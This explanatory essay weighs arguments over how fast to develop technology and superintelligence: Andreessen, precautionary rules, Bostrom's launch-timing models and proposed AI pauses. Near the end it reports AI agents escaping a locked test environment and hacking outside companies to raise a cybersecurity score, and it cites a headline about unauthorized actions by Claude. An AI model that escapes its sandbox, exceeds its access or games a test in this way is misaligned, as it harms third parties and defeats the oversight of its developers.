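The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the best-known recent case for going faster. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His firm invests in technology companies, so he has a stake in the answer. His argument is roughly:

1. New technology will prevent many deaths.
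2. Slowing its development makes it arrive later.
3. In the meantime, people will die whom it would have saved.
4. Therefore it is wrong to slow it down.

The first three steps are often true. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines had prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year, so even a short delay would have led to many more deaths. But the conclusion does not follow, because new technologies can also kill people, and delay prevents some of those deaths.

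Delays imposed by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have both caused and prevented harm. Its long ban on human trials of strep A vaccines held back protection against a deadly disease. But in 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. Counting only the deaths from delay leaves out the harm that decisions like Kelsey's prevent.

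Andreessen's comparison with murder depends on the further premise that failing to save someone is as bad as killing them. He doesn't defend this premise, and if it were true, someone who hurried a technology that then killed people would be at least as guilty as someone who delayed one that would have saved lives.

404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* argues that Andreessen attacks a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general. Bostrom, for example, calls the overall effect of past inventions overwhelmingly positive. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) says Andreessen goes too far near the end of the manifesto, where he describes a campaign against technology under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

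### Growth that pays for safety

Andreessen also argues that technology drives economic growth and that growth provides the means to solve problems, including those that technology causes. Rich countries can afford sewers, hospitals and safety inspectors, so faster technological development may make people safer by making them richer.

Growth makes people safer only if protection grows faster than danger. Growth also pays for weapons and polluting factories, and it can make laboratory equipment cheap enough for almost anyone to buy. Total carbon emissions in the United States are more than twice as high as they were 100 years ago, although Andreessen points out that emissions per person are lower. The population has about tripled since then, and the climate responds to total emissions.

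The record on other air pollution is much better. Between 1970 and 2020, American emissions of six common pollutants fell by more than three-quarters while the economy more than tripled. Growth helped to pay for cleaner cars and power stations, but companies installed pollution controls largely because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required them. The case therefore supports combining growth with regulation, but it is poor evidence that growth alone reduces pollution.

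Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. That finding covers how people share the gains from a technology, but not the harm it does. By this measure, James Buchanan Duke's cigarette machines would count as benefiting smokers because they made cigarettes much cheaper.

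### Benefits that nobody can foresee

Thierer bases his case for speed on permissionless innovation, which he defines as the view that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that those who want restrictions must show why they are necessary. He argues that nobody can foresee most of the uses people will find for an invention, so if inventors have to prove in advance that it is safe, regulators will block many uses whose value would have become clear only through trial and error. Andreessen makes a similar point with Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather all the knowledge spread among buyers and sellers.

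Thierer gives the example of 23andMe, a company that sold a $99 genetic test. In 2013 the FDA ordered it to stop marketing the test's health information, and later let it provide only some of that information. In 2023 hackers stole data on about 6.9 million of its customers. The FDA had been worried about misleading medical results, so the case supports Thierer's view that regulators are bad at predicting what will go wrong. But the customers could not get their privacy back, which is a problem for his view that people can deal with harms once they appear.

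Collingridge and Bostrom would reject that view, since some harms are hard to undo and others are permanent. Thierer partly allows for this. He says that permissionless innovation is not an absolutist position and that a compelling case of serious harm can justify precaution. They therefore disagree partly about what evidence should count as compelling before the harm happens.

Max More drafted *The Proactionary Principle* in 2004 as a set of rules for deciding whether to restrict a technology. The rules require people to count the benefits lost through a restriction as well as the harm it prevents, to judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and to keep restrictions in proportion to the likely damage. The 2005 revision adds that decision-makers should arrange in advance to review each decision. Kevin Kelly, writing about the principle on his blog The Technium, agrees that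 decisions should account for what is lost by doing nothing.

More was responding to the precautionary principle, which has several versions. The strong version in the Wingspread Declaration calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the science is uncertain, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

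Max More claims that precaution would have prevented electricity, chlorinated water and X-rays. That may be true of the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, but hardly of the Rio version. X-rays are also an awkward example for him, since many of the first people to work with them died of cancers that simple shielding could have prevented.

A more serious weakness of his own rules is that they give priority to known threats over hypothetical ones and to immediate threats over distant ones. This is sensible when there is time to learn, but every unprecedented disaster is hypothetical until it happens, so anyone who followed these rules would probably start preparing for a black ball too late.

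### Putting protection first

A third group of proposals concerns the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which gives priority to slowing technologies that increase existential risk and speeding up those that protect against threats from nature or other technologies.

The principle makes no sense if inventors learn what a ball is only after drawing it. Bostrom therefore changes the metaphor. A ball's texture now gives some clue to its colour, and elastic bands connect some of the balls, so drawing one pulls out others.

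In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as when a company that makes DNA to order checks each order for parts of deadly viruses. Defensive technologies, such as air filters, protect people without changing the dangerous technology. Substitutes, such as wind turbines in place of coal, provide the same benefit with less risk.

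Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a related proposal called "d/acc" a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The name is short for defensive acceleration, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to accelerate tools that favour defenders over attackers, and he prefers defences that don't concentrate power. Unlike Bostrom's tags, an air filter in a classroom protects children without recording what anyone does.

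Suppose that in ten years a person with ordinary laboratory skills will be able to design a dangerous airborne virus, but putting good air filters and germ-killing lamps in most public buildings will take fifteen years. People will be exposed for five years. If more funding brings the filters and lamps forward by three years, and checks on DNA orders delay easy virus design by two, both will arrive in twelve years, closing the gap without preventing either technology.

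The protection could make a large difference. Suppose each infected person infects three others five days later, and a vaccine takes 100 days to arrive, which is faster than anyone has yet managed. That leaves time for 20 rounds of infection:

| Reduction in spread | People each case infects | New cases in round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Billions, until the virus runs out of people to infect |
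| 50% | 1.5 | About 3,300 |
| 70% | 0.9 | The outbreak dies out |

If cleaner air halved the spread, an outbreak that began with one person would have infected about 10,000 people by the time the vaccine arrived. Without cleaner air, the vaccine would come too late for most of the world. Cleaner air and the vaccine together would therefore protect many more people than the vaccine alone.

It is less certain whether cleaner air could reduce spread by that much. During a measles outbreak in Philadelphia in 1941, William Wells found that about 13 percent of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54 percent in classrooms without them. The benefit was much smaller in later trials in places where children also mixed on crowded school buses. Filters and lamps would have to cover most of the places where people meet.

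### Dual use, foresight and the order of invention

Many technologies can both protect and harm, which makes it hard to speed up only the protective ones. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. Vaccine research could similarly teach someone how to evade a vaccine. An attacker would learn much less from research on better air filters, so that work is safer to speed up.

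Even a purely defensive device can make an attack more likely. A country with a very good missile shield could strike first with less fear of retaliation, a situation closer to Bostrom's type 2a. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences partly for this reason. Whether a defence makes people safer therefore depends partly on how rivals respond to it.

AI tools raise the same problem. In 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for speeding up AI applications that would help people get through dangerous years, such as tools for forecasting, for negotiating and checking agreements, and for AI safety research. They reasoned that when AI is advancing quickly, having such a tool even slightly earlier could matter a lot. But a system that forecasts well can also help an aggressor, and work on protective tools may make AI more capable in general.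 Training AI on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped turn chatbots into popular products.

Poor foresight is a problem for anyone who wants to change the order of development, as Collingridge's royal commission shows. But sometimes the danger is clear decades ahead. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break widely used encryption. The U.S. government published its first standards for encryption designed to resist such computers in 2024, when no quantum computer was close to the size needed to break existing encryption. People could prepare because they knew exactly which systems a quantum computer would break. We seldom know that much about how an AI system or a new kind of organism might do harm.

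Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and influence its timing, and that doing so can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. The examples support this modest claim.

Some people also object that the order of invention is fixed. Bostrom replies that even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, it still matters when each one arrives. This answers people who believe only that every technology will eventually come, but it doesn't show that the order can change. Drago argues that it can, citing the Apollo programme, in which the American government reached the Moon long before ordinary economic incentives would have led anyone there. The programme also gave the makers of integrated circuits an early market.

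Apollo is good evidence that governments can speed up a technology, but it doesn't show that they can hold back a profitable one. Even if they can't, differential development can still work, provided that the protective technology doesn't depend on the dangerous one. Better vaccines and more dangerous viruses need many of the same tools, so it is hard to change which comes first. Air filters are easier to develop first because they need hardly any of those tools.

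Bostrom warns that the strategy fails when protection remains much harder than attack. There may never be a good defence against nuclear explosions, for instance, and a few extra years would not change that.

### Disagreements about facts, values and trust

Andreessen and Bostrom might agree about everything in a decision except the probabilities. Suppose a government can allow a technology now or require tests first, and the outcomes have these values:

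| Choice | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | 10 | −100 |
| Test it first | 8 | −5 |

Allowing it now is better on average only if the chance of danger is below about 2 percent. Two people who accept this table but put the chance at 1 and 5 percent disagree about facts, and evidence could in principle settle their disagreement.

Others disagree about the values in the table or how to use them. Someone who cares mainly about patients alive today may think the penalty for testing should be far more than 2 points. Someone who counts future generations may think −100 is far too mild for a risk of extinction. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) cites the sociologist Steve Fuller's view that precautionary policymakers try to avoid the worst outcome while proactionary ones pursue the best. In this example, precautionary policymakers would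 always test and proactionary ones never would, whatever the probability.

Holbrook and Briggle add that people often choose a principle to suit a conclusion they already hold. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking for gas but proactionary about wind and solar power. They also think the two principles differ only in degree, because both require some knowledge before people act. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle is incoherent, since delaying a drug's approval also puts patients at risk. This objection is strong against the view that precaution always means waiting, but not against weighing the risk of the drug against the risk of delay.

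Someone might accept the other values in the table but expect the testing agency to be slow or to favour established companies, and so value testing a safe technology at only 2 instead of 8. For that person, allowing the technology now is better than testing it whenever the chance of danger is below about 8 percent. A person who distrusts the government can therefore oppose testing even while believing that the technology is more dangerous than its supporters admit. A better agency would do more to change this person's mind than further research on the technology would.

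Arnet points out that leaving AI companies unregulated also requires trust, since the public then depends on the companies' own restraint. Someone who distrusts governments and companies equally has no general reason to prefer either requiring permission or allowing freedom, but does have a reason to prefer protections that require little trust in anyone, such as clean air.

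## Calculating how long to wait

Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how long people should wait before using a technology that could either save their lives or kill everyone. Someone who is seriously ill today and someone born in five hundred years would want different delays, so the answer depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts those of people who might exist in the future. The choice between these views can change the answer by decades.

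### Losing time and losing everything

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that, on an impersonal view that adds up everyone's well-being, reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress. If civilisation eventually spreads through space, an enormous number of people could live there, so every year of delay loses a huge number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small share of the possible total, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

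If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of that time, the same expected loss as a 1 percent chance of losing everything. This assumes that the future would be that long and that good, and that possible people count as much as actual ones. Bostrom noted in the same paper that anyone who counts only existing people has more reason to hurry, because those people benefit only if the technology arrives before they die.

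One objection to an impersonal view is that it can require people to give up a great deal for others who may never exist. The standard objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. The pace of technology affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a faster and a slower world would contain different people. Someone living in a bleak future could not complain that another policy would have made them better off, because under that policy they would never have been born. Elliott's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* explains that this suggests it is permissible to create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. A growing number of philosophers accept that conclusion, and others have devised "wide" person-affecting views that avoid it.

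### Bringing the end forward

Even on an impersonal view, faster progress might seem to have lasting value, since every later generation would be a little further ahead than it would have been. Toby Ord examined this argument in 2024 and found that it depends on how humanity's history ends. Suppose a civilisation lasts five years, and progress raises the value of each year from 1 to a maximum of 4. The table shows what happens if people advance all progress by one year:

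| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| One year ahead, end one year earlier | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | none | 14 |

If something unrelated to technology ends the civilisation on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year gives it an extra year at its highest level. But if an invention reached at a certain stage ends it, advancing progress also brings the end forward by a year, and the civilisation loses the year it skipped. Ord concluded that we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether advancing all progress does any lasting good. He thought it more promising to change which kinds of progress come first.

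Someone who lives only through the first three years gets 10 instead of 7, whether or not the end moves. On a person-affecting view, the argument is therefore a reason to slow down only if the end might come within the lifetimes of people alive now.

### A rule for when to launch

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a simple model of the trade-off between launching a superintelligence now and waiting. In the model, people can launch at any time, and a failed launch would kill everyone. Safety research reduces the risk of failure, p, at a rate of s a year. Each year of waiting also carries a chance, m, that something else prevents people from ever benefiting.

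If we ignore the value of life before the launch, the aim is to make the chance of a successful launch as high as possible. At time t, that chance is

e^(−mt)·(1 − p).

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at the rate s·p, but it also puts the 1 − p chance of success at risk, at the rate m·(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when

p = m/(m + s).

If the risk starts at p₀, it takes ln(p₀/p)/s years to reach that level.

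Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls at 10 percent a year. On an impersonal view, m is the chance of extinction from other causes, which might be 0.1 percent a year. The best time to launch is then after 30 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.1/10.1, or about 1 percent. For people alive today, m must also include ordinary death. If they have 40 years left on average, m is about 2.5 percent a year, and the best time to launch is when the risk is 2.5/12.5, or 20 percent. The risk starts at that level, so for them the best time to launch is immediately.

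| | Launch now | Wait 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity reaches a successful launch | 80% | 96% |
| Chance that a person alive today does | 80% | 47% |

The two calculations differ only in whose survival counts. Someone who gave the two chances equal weight would wait about six years. A leader who controlled the launch and cared mainly about living to see the benefits would launch once the risk fell to 20 percent, while the impersonal rule would require waiting until it fell to 1 percent.

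The wait also depends on how quickly the risk falls. With the same starting risk of 20 percent, the rule gives:

| Fall in launch risk each year | Wait when m is 0.1% | Wait when m is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none |
| 1% | 79 years | none |
| 10% | 30 years | none |
| 50% | 9 years | 3 years |

The wait should be longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. If progress is very slow, with the launch risk falling by only 0.1 percent a year, waiting is pointless because other dangers would add up faster than safety research could reduce that risk. An impersonal view is therefore not always a reason for long delay.

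### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the person-affecting case in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His first calculation compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

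(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

He then allows the risk to fall while people wait. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before a successful launch and m₁ the rate after it, the expected years of life from launching at time t are

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − p)/m₁.

The first part is life before the launch. The second is life after it, for those who survive until then, if the launch succeeds. The best moment now comes when p has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). This is slightly lower than in the simple rule because the years before the launch have some value too. The table gives the best wait for different starting risks:

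| Fall in risk each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but a reader who reproduced the model found the mistake, and his formula does give 31.4.)

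For a 20 percent risk that falls by about a tenth a year, the simple rule gave no wait, but the wait is now eight months. The two results are closer than they look, because this case lies almost exactly on the boundary between launching and waiting.

### Discounting and better lives

Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years at 3 percent a year. Forty years of remaining life are then worth about 18 years, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. A successful launch therefore multiplies the value of someone's remaining life by less than two, rather than by 35. If the launch risk never fell, it would have to be below about 44 percent, rather than 97 percent, for launching to be worthwhile. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from nothing to 29 years.

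Discounting can also work the other way. If life after the launch is much better than life before it, waiting postpones the better life, and an impatient person minds that more. Take a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year:

| Discount rate | Wait if life afterwards is as good as now | Wait if it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
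| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

People also tend to dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. When Bostrom adds a typical estimate of this aversion to the middle row, the wait for a life twice as good rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Even with this aversion, the people in his calculation would launch with a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

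The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose and less time to wait than someone who is young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date even earlier.

Medical progress without superintelligence would have the opposite effect, because fewer people would die during the wait. Suppose new treatments cut the yearly death rate from 2.5 to 0.25 percent. Under the simple rule, with the same starting risk of 20 percent and the same rate of safety progress, people alive today should wait about 21 years instead of launching at once.

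### Moving fast and then pausing

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so Bostrom separates the time until AGI becomes available from any pause before people deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, since researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work.

In Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first three or four months of the pause, then at 25 percent for a year, and much more slowly after that. The first 16 months cut the risk almost in half. Suppose AGI is five years away, launching now would carry a 50 percent risk, and that risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, just long enough to get through the period when the risk falls quickly. If people could also speed up development, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor,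 slow to berth", would be to get AGI immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

The rates in these scenarios are assumptions, and the advice to hurry depends on them. If researchers learned much less from the finished system than Bostrom expects, people who had rushed to build it would have given up years of earlier safety work for very little. They might also be unable to pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, but he puts the current lead at a few months, much shorter than 1.3 years. A longer pause would need rivals to stop too.

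He also considers tests that could show whether a system is safe. People then need a policy instead of a fixed launch date, so that they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. In his model, a system with a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes a test 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent chance passes 80 percent of the time. If their risks stayed the same, the first would pass five tests in a row 59 percent of the time and the second 33 percent. Such tests would expose a terrible system fairly quickly, but they could hardly distinguish a bad system from one half as dangerous.

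Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. He leaves out future generations and several stranger considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also points out that nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence, and that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by moving development to less careful countries or becoming permanent.

### Objections to counting only the living

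The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers are too convenient because they let Bostrom deny recommending haste while publishing a paper that others will use to justify it. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study the person-affecting case first and leaving the impersonal one for a later paper, which may come too late to matter. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't show that any of the calculations are wrong.

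Häggström has a more serious objection about consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom's reply to a similar criticism, in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, partly answers this. He said that analysing the consequences of a choice can help whoever makes it, but does not settle who should make it. That defends the calculation, but the people who could launch a superintelligence might still treat a favourable result as permission.

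Asking for consent does not automatically favour waiting, since people who are dying have not agreed to a delay either. But many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and the model leaves out this distinction because it counts only the years lost.

Several forum critics objected that existing people care about more than their own years of life. They want their children to be happy, for instance, and they don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one. He said that not wanting the world to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. His reply about families is reasonable, but in the second reply he concedes that the model leaves out something many living people want.

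One reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait cuts the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, so even mild concern for the future overturns the case for an early launch in this example.

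Other participants defended the narrow focus. One argued that most people show little concern for the distant future in how they save, vote or decide whether to have children, and that a policy that delays medical progress would cause billions of deaths. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Bostrom, who did not claim that the person-affecting view was correct, suggested that it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several ethical theories.

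Another objection is that Bostrom's first model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk was acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology continue. But his later models, which he built to be more realistic, also add up expected benefits to individuals and give no extra weight to the loss of everyone at once.

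Two of the forum objections are weaker. One critic thought that, under the model, each generation should wait a few more years, so nobody would ever launch. But the launch risk falls during the wait, so repeating the calculation a year later would give a shorter wait. Others complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but it has little effect on the best launch date. If medicine made people immortal, the eight-month wait would shrink to about five months.

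Critics also asked why Bostrom assumed that everyone would share in the longer lives, and why he left out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. Unequal access and the risk of such fates would both make an early launch less attractive. If only half of those alive got the treatment, the average gain would be about half as large, although 720 years is still 18 times as long as 40. A real chance of a fate worse than death could change the answer more, but nobody has a good way to quantify it.

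### How fast extra consumption loses value

Bostrom's results depend mainly on people living longer. The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how much risk people should accept if AI mostly makes them richer. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it before switching it off for good, after which consumption stays at the level it has reached and the danger ends.

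In Jones's model, each further year of AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. Ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones assumes that people today value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, so they should start. As they get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

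The best stopping point therefore depends on how fast extra consumption loses value:

| Benefit from each doubling of consumption | Years to run AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half the last doubling | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter of the last doubling | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

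People accept a one in three chance of extinction in the first case but stop within five years in the other two, even though the growth and the danger are the same in all three. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, nobody should run the AI at all, because the ratio at which to stop would be five, and people today are already above it.

Faster growth would not remove this limit. In the second case, even infinite consumption would make life only one-sixth better than it is today, so people should accept at most a 14 percent chance of extinction to get it.

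Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality, because longer life, unlike extra consumption, doesn't lose value as people get richer. The case for taking a large risk is therefore much stronger if AI cures ageing than if it only lets people who already live comfortably buy more. This helps to explain why Bostrom's thresholds are so high.

In Jones's model, the risk stays at 1 percent a year however long people wait. The model therefore leaves out one reason for delay, which is that safety research might make AI less dangerous. Tom Houlden has since explored versions that include this possibility.

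### Growing out of a dangerous period

Jones assumes that the danger stops when people switch the AI off. But if people already have dangerous technologies, stopping progress is also risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper, later revised with Philip Trammell, that in that case faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run.

Suppose a civilisation has weapons that could destroy it, with a 0.2 percent chance of disaster each year, and needs 100 years of progress at today's pace to develop good protection. Its total risk over that time is about 18 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 50 years and the risk would be about 10 percent. If progress stopped, the danger would continue indefinitely, and disaster would eventually become almost certain.

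Aschenbrenner and Trammell give a second reason to expect growth to help. As in Jones's model, richer people value safety more relative to consumption, so they will spend a larger share of their income on it. Faster growth might raise the danger in the short run but lower the total danger over time, because it brings forward the point at which people pay for protection.

The argument is convincing for dangers that depend on how long people remain at a certain stage, such as a nuclear war that could start in any year. It doesn't work for dangers that come from taking each new step. If progress takes 100 steps and each carries a 0.2 percent risk, the total risk is 18 percent at any speed. Hurrying would raise it if that left less time to test each step. Launching a superintelligence looks more like this second kind of danger.

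The spending argument also assumes that decision-makers care about everyone's safety and act on that concern. A company that keeps most of the profit from a risky technology but bears little of the danger has much less reason to spend on protection, however rich it becomes. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, one careless actor could cause a catastrophe.

### Inputs nobody can measure

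Ordinary mortality is the only input to these models that anyone knows well. The chance of extinction from causes other than AI is a matter of judgement. The estimates in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) add up to a little under 10 percent over a century, or just under 0.1 percent a year. He presents them as rough guesses, and they include other permanent disasters as well as extinction. The simple rule would give a wait of 53 years instead of 30 if the true value were 0.01 percent a year, and 8 years if it were 1 percent.

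No one has launched a superintelligence before, so nobody can measure the risk from past launches. Informed people's estimates range from around 1 percent to almost certainty. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, the calculated wait is 16 years for a starting risk of 5 percent and 39 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. For people alive today, the answer is to launch at once if the starting risk is 5 percent and to wait 9 years if it is 50 percent.

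Jones's model depends on how much people would gain from consuming 50 times as much as they do now. Economists can only estimate that gain by extrapolating from the choices people make at ordinary incomes. The length and quality of life after a successful launch are equally speculative, but the best launch date hardly changes once the expected life is long enough, which limits how much they matter.

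How fast the launch risk falls is even harder to estimate, because no one can observe the risk itself. The rate also depends on what people do while they wait. If they waited the 30 years without making the technology safer, the launch would be as dangerous as it was at the start, and civilisation would have faced a 3 percent chance of being destroyed by something else in the meantime.

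## Proposals to slow the development of AI

Nobody can directly choose when superintelligence will arrive, so people who want to slow AI down propose limits on things that companies and governments can control, such as training runs, chips and the uses of a finished model. The proposals differ mainly in what would end the limits and who would enforce them.

### Pauses and bans

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (2023) published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules, which independent experts would oversee. The institute did not explain how to tell whether a system was more powerful, and it had no way to enforce the pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. No leading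 company announced a pause in response.

A pause of fixed length ends whether or not anyone has made AI safer. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement that set conditions instead of a date. The statement, printed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the newsletter came out, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. Such a varied group could agree partly because the statement leaves much open, including who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, which a law based on it would have to specify.

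In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The treaty would also ban research into more powerful AI methods, and its members would have to be willing to destroy a data centre in a country that refused to comply. Colleagues at the institute later drafted such an agreement, with the United States and China at its centre. The agreement would last until AI could be developed without the risk of catastrophe.

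The limit of eight chips is very low, but a higher one might not work for long. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous system falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years and about five in nine years. A treaty that limited chips but allowed research would therefore gradually stop working.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy it, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*.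 *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the bill as forthcoming when the two announced it on 3 September 2026.

The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower standard than an intellect far beyond the most gifted humans, and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet it. The ban would also stay in force even if researchers learned to build such systems safely, unless Congress repealed it.

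### From the employees' letter to a draft law

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, reach a specified level of capability. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) calls "pacing" the more anodyne term and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping.

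In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A week later 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

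The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most signatories he knew wanted only a temporary slowdown, with AI development still much faster than it is today.

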